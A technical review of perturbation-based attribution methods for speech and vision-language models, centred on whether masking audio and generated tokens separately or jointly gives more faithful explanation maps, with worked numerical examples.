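In *Echoes of Phonetics*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) kept the top 3% of each audio map and checked whether these points matched the acoustic features that people use to recognise speech sounds. For vowels spoken by men, the points included the first two formants, the main resonances of the vocal tract, more than 70% of the time, but the fourth formant only 29% of the time. The match was poor for sounds without a clear peak of energy, such as *f*, at 20% for men and 8% for women. The researchers suggest that the model compensates in some other way when a sound is indistinct. It may well rely on the words it has already written, and a token map could show whether these matter more for words with indistinct sounds.

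The other two studies ask how speech translation models choose grammatical gender. If an English speaker says "I was curious", an Italian translation needs "curioso" for a man or "curiosa" for a woman, and the words alone don't settle which. *The Unheard Alternative* replaces KL divergence with a score that compares the two forms. With p(t) as the probability of the word the model chose and p(f) as the probability of the alternative, the score of one run is

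p(t) / (p(t) + p(f)) before masking, minus the same fraction after masking.

Suppose "curiosa" has probability 0.6 and "curioso" 0.2, so the fraction is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If masking a patch halves both probabilities, the fraction stays at 0.75 and the patch scores zero, because it made the word more likely but did not affect its gender. If masking makes both probabilities 0.3, the fraction falls to 0.5 and the patch scores 0.25.

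The resulting maps identified audio that affected the choice. In translations into French, hiding the 5% of the spectrogram ranked highest by the maps changed feminine forms to masculine in over 70% of the cases where the model still produced one of the two forms. Changes from masculine to feminine levelled off at around 30%, perhaps because the model uses the masculine by default and needs no particular sound to do so.

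The missing token map is a real gap here, because an earlier word in the translation may already have marked the speaker as a woman. The audio map holds that word fixed, so it measures only what the voice adds to it. *The Unheard Alternative* suggests that some of its models may rely on previously generated tokens as well as on the audio. Masking those tokens and computing the same score would test this directly.

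*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) studies the text side by replacing the encoder's whole output with zeros, so the decoder can predict only from the prefix and what it learned in training. Without the audio, the models strongly favoured masculine forms, and with it they could override that preference. The audio maps also showed that the more accurate model did this by using first-person pronouns such as "I" to connect the gendered word to the speaker's voice. Zeroing the encoder's output shows what the text side favours as a whole, but not which generated token, if any, was responsible.

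### Measuring a whole side

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that, for images, comparing all of the input with none of it is not a reliable way to find out whether a token depends on the input, though it seems the simplest. As parts of an image are revealed one after another, a token's probability may rise and then fall again. Its probability with the full image can therefore be close to its probability with no image, even when the image had a large effect in between.

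Their method, EAGLE, varies the image while the prompt and the generated prefix stay fixed. One of their examples is the caption "A cat is perched on a banana tree with green bananas and leaves." To explain a word in it, EAGLE divides the image into regions and looks for a set S that makes the word likely when the model can see nothing else, and unlikely when S is missing:

F(S) = p(word | only S visible) + (1 − p(word | S hidden))

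It builds the set one region at a time, always adding the region that increases F most. The result is a ranking of all the regions. EAGLE then reveals them in that order and calculates an influence score,

I = Σ (p_r − p_min),

where p_r is the word's probability with the top r regions visible and p_min is the lowest of these probabilities. A high score means that the word depends on the image. Chen and colleagues interpret a low one as reliance on language priors, which are the model's expectations about what word comes next.

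As an invented example, suppose "bananas" has a probability of 0.5 without the image, and revealing four regions in turn changes it to 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and finally 0.5. The difference between the full image and no image is zero. The influence score adds the differences from 0.5 after each region is revealed, which gives 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.9. A word like "of" might stay at 0.95 throughout, and its influence score would be zero.

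The score is unsigned, so it would also be large if the word's probability fell steadily as more of the image appeared, even though the image would then be evidence against the word. EAGLE also never masks any text, so it identifies language priors only by elimination. A low score could mean that the word followed from the prompt, that it followed from the caption so far, or that the model would have written it anyway. Masking the text while keeping the image fixed, which is the other half of the separate procedure, would help to distinguish these cases.

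Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE beat earlier methods on image captions by an average of 20% on the insertion test and 13% on the deletion test. Some of that advantage comes from F itself, which is higher when the probability is high with the chosen regions visible and low with them hidden. The two tests measure almost the same thing.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà did perturb both sides in their 2021 work on translation, but their noise method gives one number for each side instead of a map. The noise on each token's vector has a standard deviation equal to 1% of that vector's length. Over N noisy runs, the contribution of the source is the variance

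C_source = (1/N) Σ (P_n − P̄)²,

where P_n is the token's probability in run n and P̄ is the average over the runs. The contribution of the prefix has the same formula.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà illustrate this with a German speech that opens by greeting colleagues and thanking a Mr Burtone. The prefix contributed heavily to predicting "gentlemen", which follows "ladies and". The model split "Burtone" into several pieces, predicting the first almost entirely from the source and the later ones from the source with some help from the pieces already written. They needed a separate gradient-based calculation to find out which prefix tokens mattered, and for "gentlemen" it pointed to "ladies".

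These contributions are useful for judging which side a token depends on more, but their ratio exaggerates the difference. Suppose noise on the source gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, while noise on the prefix gives 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. The source moves the probability ten times as far, but its variance is a hundred times as large. The noise is also very mild, so it measures how sensitive the prediction is to a slight change in the words, whereas masking measures what happens when the words are missing. If a model is nearly certain of a token, 1% noise on either side may not change the token's probability, even if the model could not predict the token without one of them.

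### The cost in forward passes

A forward pass is one run of the model from input to prediction. SPES needs 20,000 passes with masked audio, 2,000 with masked tokens, and one with nothing masked. When the transcript is fixed, a Transformer decoder can calculate its predictions for every position in a single pass, so one masked recording provides a result for all seven output tokens. Running separate passes for each token would take 154,000 masked passes.

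The token map requires only a tenth as many passes as the audio map, and each pass can take less computation. The audio doesn't change in the token runs, so the encoder has to process it only once, whereas it has to run again for every audio run. Computing time is therefore not much of a reason to leave out the token map.

The total computing time is still long. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation*, the smallest model took about 2.5 minutes to transcribe roughly three hours of English speech on one graphics processor, and generating the explanations took about 27 hours. For the largest model, with 878 million parameters, the explanations took six to eight days. Fucci and colleagues found that the time SPES needs grows with the square of the recording's length.

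Chen and colleagues report that EAGLE needs ½N² + ½N passes through the model for N image regions, or 2,080 passes for 64 regions. The number doubles if the model processes the visible and hidden versions of each candidate set separately. In their captioning test with LLaVA-1.5, EAGLE took 258 seconds, while two gradient-based methods took 15 and 36 seconds. But EAGLE used 16 gigabytes of memory, compared with 37 and 48 for the gradient-based methods, because perturbation doesn't have to store the intermediate results that gradients require.

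## Perturbing both together in speech recognition

SPES could also produce both of its maps from a single set of runs, by masking audio and tokens at the same time. Fucci and colleagues tried this while tuning the method, and the joint version gave a much less faithful audio map at every setting. No later study seems to have repeated the comparison, so the evidence against joint perturbation in speech recognition comes from this one experiment. It is also unclear why joint masking did so badly.

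### The joint runs

Suppose we want to explain "next" in "So what was the next step?" The prefix has five tokens: the start marker, "So", "what", "was" and "the". A joint run masks each patch of the spectrogram with probability p_spec and each of these tokens with probability p_tok. The result of the run is

r_joint = KL(Ψ(X, Y), Ψ(X′, Y′)),

and it counts towards the score of every patch and every token that was missing. The scores are again averages over the runs in which an element was missing.

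A patch can therefore get credit for a token that was masked in the same run, but averaging over many runs should even this out. As an invented example, take two patches and one token whose effects add, and let each be missing from half of the runs. With every combination included, the scores are:

| Element | Effect when masked alone | Separate score | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
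| Patch B | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Token | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

Joint masking adds 0.5 to both patches' scores, because the token is missing from half of the runs used to score each patch. Patch B's score rises from 67% to 84% of patch A's, so the map looks flatter, but patch A still scores 0.15 higher. SPES removes this flattening by subtracting each map's average and dividing by its standard deviation before combining the maps of different tokens.

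Joint masking therefore does no harm in this example. It would damage the audio map only if there were too few runs for the token's effect to even out, or if the effects were not additive.

Joint masking would save little computing time. One set of 20,000 joint runs would replace 22,000 separate ones, and the 2,000 runs that mask only the generated tokens are the faster ones. The main reason to try joint masking is what it might reveal about the input and the generated tokens together.

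### The comparison

Fucci and colleagues compared the procedures on their 113-million-parameter English recogniser. They randomly chose 130 utterances lasting 5 to 10 seconds from the development set of MuST-C, a corpus of TED talks. For each utterance, they averaged the audio maps of all the tokens into one map. They removed the highest-scoring 5% of the spectrogram, then the next 5%, and so on, and had the recogniser transcribe what remained each time. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve of word error rates, which amounts to their average, with any rate above 100% counted as 100%. A higher score means that removing the top-ranked audio degraded the transcript sooner.

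| p_tok | Joint | Separate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.72 | 94.49 | 10.77 |
| 0.2 | 79.77 | 94.48 | 14.71 |
| 0.3 | 77.48 | 94.45 | 16.97 |
| 0.4 | 74.36 | 94.50 | 20.14 |
| 0.5 | 71.02 | 94.49 | 23.47 |
| 0.6 | 69.79 | 94.48 | 24.69 |
| 0.7 | 66.57 | 94.47 | 27.90 |
| 0.8 | 63.31 | 94.42 | 31.11 |
| 0.9 | 62.71 | 94.42 | 31.71 |
| Average | 72.08 | 94.47 | 22.39 |

The joint score falls with every increase in p_tok. The separate score stays between 94.42 and 94.50, as expected, because the separate audio runs never mask a token. Its small differences between rows probably come from a later step, where SPES rescales the audio map and the token map for each prediction to a shared range from 0 to 1. This can slightly change how much weight each prediction gets in the sentence map.

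The best separate score is 10.78 points above the best joint score. The recogniser's word error rate on intact test recordings is 10.8%. If removing audio had no effect until some point and then ruined the transcript completely, a gap of 10.78 points would mean having to remove another 12% of the spectrogram to reach that point. At p_tok 0.9, it would mean another 36%.

The gap is also large compared with the effect of other choices in SPES. Even replacing KL divergence with the drop in the token's probability lowered the score by only about 5 points. With p_tok at 0.7 or higher, joint masking did worse in validation than Bubble Noise, an older method that covers the spectrogram with noise except for randomly placed elliptical openings. Bubble Noise scored 69.40 with only 1,000 runs.

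The table gives one score for each setting and doesn't show how much the scores would vary with different random masks. But all nine gaps are in the same direction and the smallest is more than 10 points, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

### Limits of the comparison

Joint masking may be able to score higher than 83.72, which comes from the lowest value of p_tok in the table. If p_tok were zero, a joint run would leave the prefix intact and would be the same as a separate audio run, so the joint score should rise to about 94.5 as p_tok approaches zero. A value such as 0.02 would probably have given a higher score than 83.72. The token map would be less reliable, however, because each token would be missing from only about 400 of 20,000 runs, compared with 800 of the 2,000 token runs in the separate procedure.

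Fucci and colleagues also chose the spectrogram settings, including the number of patches and the masking probability of 0.5, before they tried joint masking. The best masking probability can change with the procedure. When they masked individual points of the spectrogram instead of patches, 0.7 worked best, and 0.5 scored 4.5 points lower. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* also settled on 0.7 for masking the encoder's output vectors. A joint procedure with its own settings might therefore do better than the table suggests, although a gain of 4.5 points wouldn't close a gap of more than 10.

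The same applies to the normalisation. Dividing each token's audio map by its standard deviation raised the score by 2.57 points on average when the prefix was intact. It also gives every map similar weight in the sentence map, which is a disadvantage if joint masking has made some maps mostly noise.

The test removes only audio, so joint masking could have made the token scores better or worse without affecting the table. The recogniser also keeps the words it has generated during the test, which makes the conditions closer to the separate audio runs, where the prefix is present, than to the joint runs. A joint map could score poorly on this test even if it accurately described a recogniser that had lost part of its prefix.

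The test uses one map for the whole sentence, so it can miss errors in the maps for single tokens. Suppose joint masking gives the sound of "step" credit for the word "next". The sound of "step" would rank high in the sentence map anyway, because the recogniser needs it for "step". The map for "next" would be misleading, but the deletion score would hardly change.

The paper doesn't give the number of joint runs or describe how the audio and token masks were combined. The number could matter a great deal, because the separate procedure's score on the full test set fell from 92.54 to 75.22 when Fucci and colleagues cut its audio runs from 20,000 to 1,000. If the joint version had only the 2,000 runs that SPES uses for tokens, the small number alone could account for much of the gap. Anyone repeating the experiment could first check the released code for both details.

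The comparison covers only one model and one task. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* later provided wider support for the separate audio map, using it with models of 125, 474 and 878 million parameters. Deletion scores were between 90.8 and 97.0 for recognising English and Italian speech. For translation between the two languages, where the test tracks translation quality and a lower score is better, they were between 2.3 and 2.7. Neither this study nor *The Unheard Alternative* reports a joint version, so the size of the gap between joint and separate perturbation is unknown for other models and for translation.

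### Do the tokens blur the audio map?

Fucci and colleagues suggest that this result occurs because the prefix has fewer elements than the spectrogram, so joint perturbation masks prefix tokens more often, which can "blur" the audio map.

Taken literally, this doesn't fit the way SPES masks tokens. If each element is masked independently, its chance of being masked doesn't depend on how many other elements there are. With p_tok at 0.1 and p_spec at 0.5, each token would be masked in about 2,000 of 20,000 runs and each patch in about 10,000. The tokens would be masked only a fifth as often as the patches, yet the joint score is already more than 10 points lower.

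SPES defines p_tok as a probability for each token, and nothing in the paper suggests that the joint version worked differently. The explanation would make sense if every run instead masked a fixed number of elements from each side. For example, if each run masked one token and one patch, each of five tokens would be masked in a fifth of the runs, and each of 3,000 patches in one run in 3,000.

A more plausible version of the idea looks at how many runs have any damage to the prefix. For n tokens, the share of runs with at least one token missing is

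1 − (1 − p_tok)ⁿ.

At p_tok 0.1, the chance that at least one token in the prefix is damaged is 41% for five tokens and 88% for 20. Our two-second recording has seven tokens by the time the recogniser predicts the question mark, so a ten-second utterance can easily reach 20. Even at the lowest setting in the table, most of the runs used to explain the later words of a sentence would have a damaged prefix. The damage becomes more common as the prefix gets longer, whereas the original explanation depends on the prefix being short.

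This helps explain why the score drops so sharply between p_tok 0 and 0.1, but not why it keeps falling after that. With 20 tokens, 99% of the runs already have a damaged prefix at p_tok 0.2, so that share can hardly grow, yet the joint score falls by another 17 points between 0.2 and 0.9.

Damage to the prefix is also not enough to spoil the audio map. As the example with two patches showed, adding the same amount to every patch leaves their order unchanged. The damage must affect the patches unevenly or change how much they matter. The two mechanisms below could do that, but they are hypotheses based on how the procedure works, not on experiments testing them.

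### Sampling noise

Assume that the effects of audio and tokens add. The result of each run is then A + B, where A depends only on the missing patches and B only on the missing tokens. A patch's expected score is

(the average of A over runs in which the patch is missing) + (the average of B over all runs).

The second average is the same for every patch, so it drops out of the expected ranking but still leaves some error in a random sample of runs. With σ_A and σ_B as the standard deviations of A and B, and n as the number of runs in which the patch is missing, the standard error of its score is

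√((σ_A² + σ_B²) / n).

Separate masking removes σ_B from this formula. Suppose σ_A is 0.3, σ_B is 2 and n is 10,000. The standard error is then 0.3/100 = 0.003 with separate masking and √(0.09 + 4)/100 ≈ 0.020 with joint masking, almost seven times as large.

A standard deviation of 2 for the tokens is high but possible. Suppose the recogniser gives "next" a probability of 90%, and masking one particular token lowers it to 1%. If one other word has the rest of the probability in both cases, the KL divergence is about 3.8. If that token is masked in half of the runs and no other token matters, the standard deviation is 1.9. The start marker might be such a token, because it scores highly in the token maps. Fucci and colleagues trained the recogniser with gaps in the audio but mention no equivalent for the prefix, so missing tokens may disturb it more than missing audio.

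The extra noise can push important patches down the ranking, as in a hypothetical spectrogram of 3,000 patches where 100 matter equally and the rest don't matter at all. For σ_A to be 0.3, each important patch must have an effect of 0.06. If each patch is missing from half of the runs, an important patch has an expected lead of 0.03 over an unimportant one. With separate masking, this lead is ten times the standard error, and the 100 important patches will almost certainly take the top 100 places. With joint masking, it is only 1.5 times the standard error. The top 5% of the map (150 patches), which the deletion test removes first, would then contain only about 60 of the important patches and 90 that don't matter.

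More runs would solve the problem, but reducing the standard error from 0.020 back to 0.003 would take about 45 times as many, or roughly 900,000 instead of 20,000.

In the experiment with fewer runs, cutting 20,000 runs to 1,000 made every standard error about 4.5 times as large, and the separate procedure lost 17 points. Joint masking would increase the noise by the same factor if σ_B were about 4.4 times σ_A. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because the one with fewer runs used the full test set, which includes longer recordings. But the 17-point loss suggests that noise could account for losses as large as many of those in the table.

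Noise is also consistent with the sharp drop at the beginning. If the tokens' effects add, σ_B is proportional to √(p_tok × (1 − p_tok)), so σ_B is zero when p_tok is zero and reaches 60% of its maximum when p_tok is 0.1.

But the noise peaks at 0.5 and is back to 60% by 0.9. If noise were the whole explanation, joint masking should do about as well at 0.9 as at 0.1, but it does 21 points worse. Actual KL divergences may not add in this way, and the noise would peak later if each further missing token did more damage than the one before. It would still have to shrink as p_tok approached 1, because nearly every run would then be missing the whole prefix. Noise from the tokens therefore explains the early losses well but not the later ones.

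The noise affects the token map much less. In the invented example, masking the audio as well as the tokens raises the standard deviation of a run's result only from 2 to 2.02, so the token scores become about 1% less precise for the same number of runs. With 20,000 joint runs instead of 2,000 token runs, they would be about three times as precise. If the effects are additive, joint masking could improve the token map while spoiling the audio map.

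### Losing the place in the audio

The effects may not add, because the prefix helps the decoder find the relevant part of the recording. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* gives the weights with which a decoder layer draws on the audio as

softmax(QKᵀ / √d).

The vectors in K come from the encoder's output, and d is their length. The vectors in Q come from the decoder's state, which contains information from the prefix. If the prefix changes, Q changes, and the decoder may draw on a different part of the audio.

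After "So what was the", the recogniser needs the sound that follows "the". If "was" and "the" are missing, the remaining words may not show how much of the recording it has already transcribed. It might then rely on a wider stretch of audio to locate the next word, and the sounds of neighbouring words would matter more.

For an invented example, suppose masking the sound of "next" has an effect of 1.0 while the prefix is intact, and masking the sound of "the" has an effect of 0.2. When the decoder has lost its place, the effects are 0.1 and 0.6. Averaging over all the runs gives these effects:

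| Share of runs in which the decoder loses its place | Sound of "next" | Sound of "the" |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.52 |

At 80%, the order reverses. More runs would make the estimates of 0.28 and 0.52 more precise, but the sound of "next" still wouldn't rank first.

This hypothesis fits the later part of the comparison well. As p_tok rises towards 0.9, more runs measure the audio's effect on a decoder with hardly any prefix, and the joint score keeps falling. The hypothesis fits the early part less well, because at p_tok 0.1 the decoder still has 90% of its tokens on average. One missing token might be enough if it is an important one, such as the latest token or the start marker, and at least one of those two would be missing from 19% of the runs.

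Some indirect evidence suggests that the decoder finds its place in the audio in stages. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* found that, in the smallest model it examined, the attention weights of the first two decoder layers barely correlated with the audio map (0.11 and 0.18), while the correlations for the next four layers were between 0.44 and 0.59. We would expect this if the early layers mainly processed the prefix and the later ones used the result to find the right sounds, but a low correlation could have many other causes.

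There are also reasons to doubt that the deletion scores are low because the decoder loses its place. Masking sets a token's vector to zero, but a Transformer usually adds position information separately. If that information survives the masking, it still indicates that the next token is the sixth, which narrows down the decoder's place in a short sentence.

A more serious problem is that the deletion test uses a map of the whole sentence. Moving credit for "next" from its own sound to the sound of "the" would barely change that map, because the recogniser needs each sound for some word. Losing the place in the audio would lower the score substantially only if it moved credit to audio the recogniser doesn't need for any word, or to the wrong frequencies.

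Frequency information matters a great deal for this test. In *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, the full audio maps scored 91.3 for the smallest model. Keeping only the highest value at each moment, which discards the frequency information, lowered the score to 52.9. A map can therefore place every word correctly in time and still score badly, so the low joint scores don't necessarily mean that the maps point to the wrong moments.

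Perturbing the prefix could also shrink the audio effects without changing their order. If missing tokens have already ruined the prediction, masking some audio may not make it much worse. Every patch would then have a smaller effect, while the noise from the tokens remained. The important patches would be harder to distinguish, though they would still rank first in a large enough sample. If their effects halved, it would take four times as many runs to rank them equally well.

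This, combined with sampling noise, seems the most likely explanation for the whole table. The noise rises quickly as soon as some tokens are missing, which accounts for the early drop. At higher values of p_tok the noise levels off, but the audio effects continue to shrink because fewer and fewer runs have a usable prefix. This explanation requires only that the decoder benefit less from the same sounds, not that it rely on different ones.

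### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Part of the answer needs no new runs, because the separate procedure already produces one set of results from masking only the audio and another from masking only the tokens. The standard deviations of these two sets are estimates of σ_A and σ_B for each predicted token. If σ_B is no larger than σ_A, joint masking would raise the standard errors by at most about 40%, and noise couldn't explain losses of 10 points or more.

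If σ_B is much larger, an analyst could try to remove the noise from the joint runs. A five-token prefix has only 32 possible token masks, so at p_tok 0.5 each would occur about 625 times in 20,000 runs. Subtracting each token mask's average result from the runs that used it removes the tokens' own effect. Scoring the patches with what is left would bring the standard error in the example back down to about 0.003. Longer prefixes have too many masks for this, but the analyst could use a regression to estimate each token's effect and subtract it in the same way. If the deletion score improved greatly, that would mean noise caused much of the gap, and joint masking would be practical without hundreds of thousands of extra runs.

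Adding runs is a less efficient way to test the same thing, since 80,000 runs would only halve the standard error. But it requires no assumption about how the tokens' effects combine.

To find out whether the prefix changes which sounds matter, the analyst could mask the same tokens in every run. For "next", the analyst might hide "was" and "the" throughout while masking the audio at random as usual. Comparing each run with the prediction from the intact audio and the same masked prefix isolates the effect of the audio. Because the same tokens are missing every time, they add no noise, and any consistent difference from the ordinary audio map must come from an interaction between the audio and the prefix.

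The word boundaries that Fucci and colleagues used to check their separate maps would help interpret the result. If the high scores for "next" spread into the neighbouring words, the decoder has probably lost its position in the audio. If they stay within the boundaries of "next" but the KL divergences behind them are smaller, the same sounds still matter but have less effect. The comparison has to use the scores before normalisation, because dividing each map by its standard deviation would hide the decrease.

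## When the two sides carry the same information

Masking one side at a time can miss information that both sides contain. Suppose a woman says "I was curious and happy" and a speech translation model writes "Ero curiosa e contenta" in Italian. "Contenta" is the feminine form of "happy"; a man would say "contento". The model can choose the form from the speaker's voice or from "curiosa", which it has already written in the feminine. If we mask only one of these, the model can still get the gender from the other. Separate perturbation therefore scores both near zero, and only a run that masks both shows that the choice depended on them.

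The strongest argument for joint perturbation is that the input and the generated tokens can carry the same information. The poor joint scores in speech recognition don't refute it, because the deletion test removed only audio and counted the errors in each new transcript. It didn't test whether the scores identified information that the audio and the prefix shared.

### The four-run check

Four runs can detect the problem for whole sides. The analyst runs the model with nothing masked, with the input masked, with the prefix masked, and with both masked. If D_X, D_Y and D_XY are the drops in the prediction's score in the three masked runs, then

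interaction = D_XY − D_X − D_Y.

For the Italian sentence, a suitable score is the log odds of the feminine form, ln(p(contenta) / p(contento)). Suppose this is 4 with nothing masked, which means odds of about 55 to 1, and −1 with both sides masked, when the masculine leads by 2.7 to 1. D_XY is then 5. These are three invented ways to arrive at that total:

| Case | D_X | D_Y | D_XY | Interaction |
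|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Either side is enough | 0 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| Both sides are needed | 5 | 5 | 5 | −5 |

If the effects add, the separate scores of 3 and 2 account for the whole drop. If either side alone is enough, the separate scores miss the effect entirely. If both sides are needed, the separate scores total 10 because they count the same effect twice. A recogniser might need both sides if it identifies "next" from its sound but can't find that sound in the recording without the prefix.

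Masking both sides also shows whether the two sides are redundant or the model is using a default. If the speaker is a man, the model may write "contento" in all four runs, because speech translation models tend to favour the masculine when they have no evidence of gender. All three drops are then 0. The two separate drops are also 0 when either side is enough on its own, but in this case the model needs neither.

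The interaction depends on the scale of the score. In the case where the effects add, it changes if we replace the log odds with the feminine form's share of the two probabilities, the score used in *The Unheard Alternative*. The share starts at 0.98 and drops by 0.25 without the input, 0.10 without the prefix and 0.71 without either, so the interaction is now +0.36 and looks like redundancy. This happens because a share, unlike log odds, can't exceed 1, so a nearly certain prediction loses little when one of two good pieces of evidence disappears. The evidence for redundancy is most convincing when both single drops are close to zero and the joint drop is large, because that pattern appears on either scale.

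With a fixed transcript, the check needs four passes to cover every token, compared with about 22,000 for SPES. But it doesn't identify which sounds or words overlap.

### What random joint masking recovers

Random joint masking includes all four kinds of run. With one element on each side and a masking probability of 0.5, each kind makes up a quarter of the runs. The input's score is the average over the runs that mask it. Half of those runs also mask the prefix, so the score is (D_X + D_XY) / 2. Similarly, the prefix's score is (D_Y + D_XY) / 2.

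| Case | Separate scores (input, prefix) | Joint scores (input, prefix) |
|---|---|---|
| The effects add | 3, 2 | 4, 3.5 |
| Either side is enough | 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Both sides are needed | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Joint masking recovers the effect that separate masking misses, but it still counts the effect twice when both sides are needed. Shapley values avoid this by dividing the total effect into shares that add up to it. The joint scores also don't show that the two sides overlap, since two independent effects of about 1.67 each would give the same 2.5 and 2.5. The analyst can distinguish these cases by splitting the runs that mask the input by whether the prefix is also masked, and averaging each group separately.

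In general, if p is the chance that a run masks the other side, the input's score is

(1 − p) × D_X + p × D_XY.

When either side alone is enough, this is 5p, which is only 0.5 at a masking probability of 0.1. Joint masking therefore detects redundancy best when p_tok is high, but high values of p_tok also did the most damage to the audio map in speech recognition.

### Should duplicates get credit?

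Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, argue that redundant information should score zero. They call their method RISE, though it is unrelated to the image method of the same name. It divides the context into units such as instructions and retrieved passages and scores each unit by its conditional mutual information with the output,

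I(C_i ; T | all other units),

where C_i is the unit and T is the model's next-token distribution. This measures how much the unit tells us about the output if we already know the rest of the context.

Sengupta and colleagues argue that repeating an instruction shouldn't make it look more important, and that crediting every copy suggests several independent sources agreed. In their example, someone asks the way to a café. Person A says to walk two blocks and turn left, and person B repeats the advice. The researchers want an explanation of the left turn to give A most of the credit and B almost none. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score zero under their definition, which would leave the turn unexplained.

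They also hope to stop malicious instructions from gaining credibility through repetition, but an attacker who inserted the same instruction twice could keep both copies out of the explanation.

Separate perturbation measures what is lost by removing one element. Its score of zero is therefore reasonable if the analyst wants to know that, for instance to shorten a prompt, but misleading if the analyst wants to know why the model wrote "contenta".

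### Evidence that the prefix replaces the input

Vision-language models that reason in writing are likely to show redundancy between the image and the text, because they describe the image as they go. *ReMAP* (2026) generates one chain of reasoning for each question, then shuffles the image's patches and checks how often the most likely next token changes. On V*Bench, a set of questions about images, the rate fell from 15.43% early in the reasoning to 2.36% late in it. On another set, BLINK, it fell from 13.27% to 2.45%.

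The effect on whole answers is similar. In *MM-ContextFold*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that use search tools to answer questions about images. Removing the images from the first step onwards lowered accuracy by 25.2 percentage points. Removing them from the second step onwards lowered it by 3.9 points, and by the fourth step removing them made almost no difference. They also had another model label passages of the agents' reasoning. At the first step, it labelled 95.2% of the passages as taking new information from the images. From the second step onwards, the most common label was for passages that relied on visual information already in the text.

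This is good evidence that text can replace an image, but the text in the context includes search results as well as the model's own output, and those results may describe the same thing as the image. The agents also continued generating after losing the images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the images' effect on a fixed prefix.

Both studies measure only D_X, which could also be small because the model has stopped using the image. *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) removed the image at eight stages of reasoning and concluded that, after about halfway, models rely too much on their own text and forget the image. The prefix-masked run could distinguish forgetting from redundancy. Suppose the model has written that a car is red, and we mask those words but leave the image. If the model can still read the colour from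 the image, D_Y is small and the two sides are interchangeable. If it has stopped using the image, D_Y is large. The drops from masking the image, the words and both might then be 0, 5 and 5, with no interaction.

Xu and Durrett (2021) ran a similar half of the check on summarisation in *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution*. They removed the news article from a BART summariser's input and kept the summary written so far. They also gave the same prefix to the original BART language model, which had no training in summarisation. Without the article, both models nearly reproduced the summariser's prediction with the article for 17.6% of the tokens in one dataset, and neither did for 69.6%.

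One of Xu and Durrett's examples is "Khan" generated after "Sadiq". The article mentions "Mr Khan", so it probably supports the surname too, but they didn't mask "Sadiq" to test whether the article alone would have been enough. "Khan" could therefore also be a case where only the prefix matters.

Another example shows why all four runs should use the same model. After "Danny Welbeck was named man of the", the original language model gives "match" a probability of 0.99 without the article. The summariser gives "year" 0.99 without the article and "match" 0.99 with it. Only the summariser's own runs show that its prediction of "match" depends on the article.

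*CASE* (2026) comes closer to measuring an interaction, because it disturbs both the question and the written reasoning. It masks part of the question and measures how much the answer depends on the reasoning. With Llama-3.1-8B on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions, masking 10% of the question raised two measures of this dependence, from 0.326 to 0.415 and from 0.222 to 0.256. Accuracy barely changed, from 71.8% to 71.2%. We would expect this if the question and the reasoning shared some information, because the answer would then depend more on the reasoning when part of the question was masked.

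Masking the whole question may also remove any indication of which statement to judge, so the model can fail even if the reasoning is correct. In a four-run check on a prompt, it is better to mask the facts and leave the instructions in place.

The choice of replacement also matters when masking the prefix. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix of a translation with a random sentence in the target language, the source's share of the contributions dropped sharply, even with a random prefix of one token. If the source and the prefix were interchangeable, losing the real prefix should have made the model rely more on the source. But a random sentence adds misleading information as well as removing the real prefix, and the model seems to have followed it, so a blank prefix is a better test of redundancy.

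### Copies on the same side

Redundancy within one side is less of a problem for separate perturbation because each run masks several elements at once, but a run reveals the effect only if it masks every copy. Suppose ten patches contain the same information and any one of them is enough. With a masking probability of 0.5, all ten are missing in only 1 of 1,024 runs, or about 20 of 20,000. If losing all ten has an effect of 5, each patch scores about 0.01.

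Larger patches help, because two patches that cover the same ten pieces are both missing in a quarter of the runs. A higher masking probability also helps, since at 0.7 all ten pieces are missing in about 1 run in 35. But a higher probability makes other elements harder to detect. If five patches are all needed, losing any one of them has the full effect of 5. At a high masking probability, at least one of the five is already missing in nearly every run, so masking another changes nothing.

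If each element is masked with probability p, a redundant patch's expected lead over an irrelevant one is 5p⁹(1 − p), and a needed patch's lead is 5(1 − p)⁵:

| Masking probability | Ten patches, any one is enough | Five patches, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001 | 2.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | below 0.001 |

No single probability suits both, so the best value depends on how much redundancy there is.

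The validation experiments for SPES fit this pattern. Fucci and colleagues tried masking patches with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With the number of patches they chose, the deletion scores were 93.28, 95.37 and 91.88 respectively. After normalisation, 0.5 was the best value in all ten patch settings they tested.

For single points of the spectrogram, the best masking probability was 0.7, with a score of 79.29. At 0.9 the score fell to 58.67. Fucci and colleagues suggest that masking scattered points leaves enough of their neighbours for the model to recover the missing information. Masking a patch removes many of those neighbours at once, so patches need a lower masking probability.

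In another comparison with only 1,000 runs, large patches (20, 40 and 60 per second) scored 79.71, and the usual small ones scored 75.22. Using fewer patches also reduces sampling noise, so redundancy may explain only part of the difference.

The evidence for tokens is much weaker. Fucci and colleagues observe that low values of p_tok worked well, and attribute this to the prefix having fewer elements and less redundancy than the spectrogram. That explanation is plausible for a short transcript. But the separate scores differed by less than 0.1 point across all values of p_tok, and the test never deletes a token, so the experiment can't establish which value gives the best token map.

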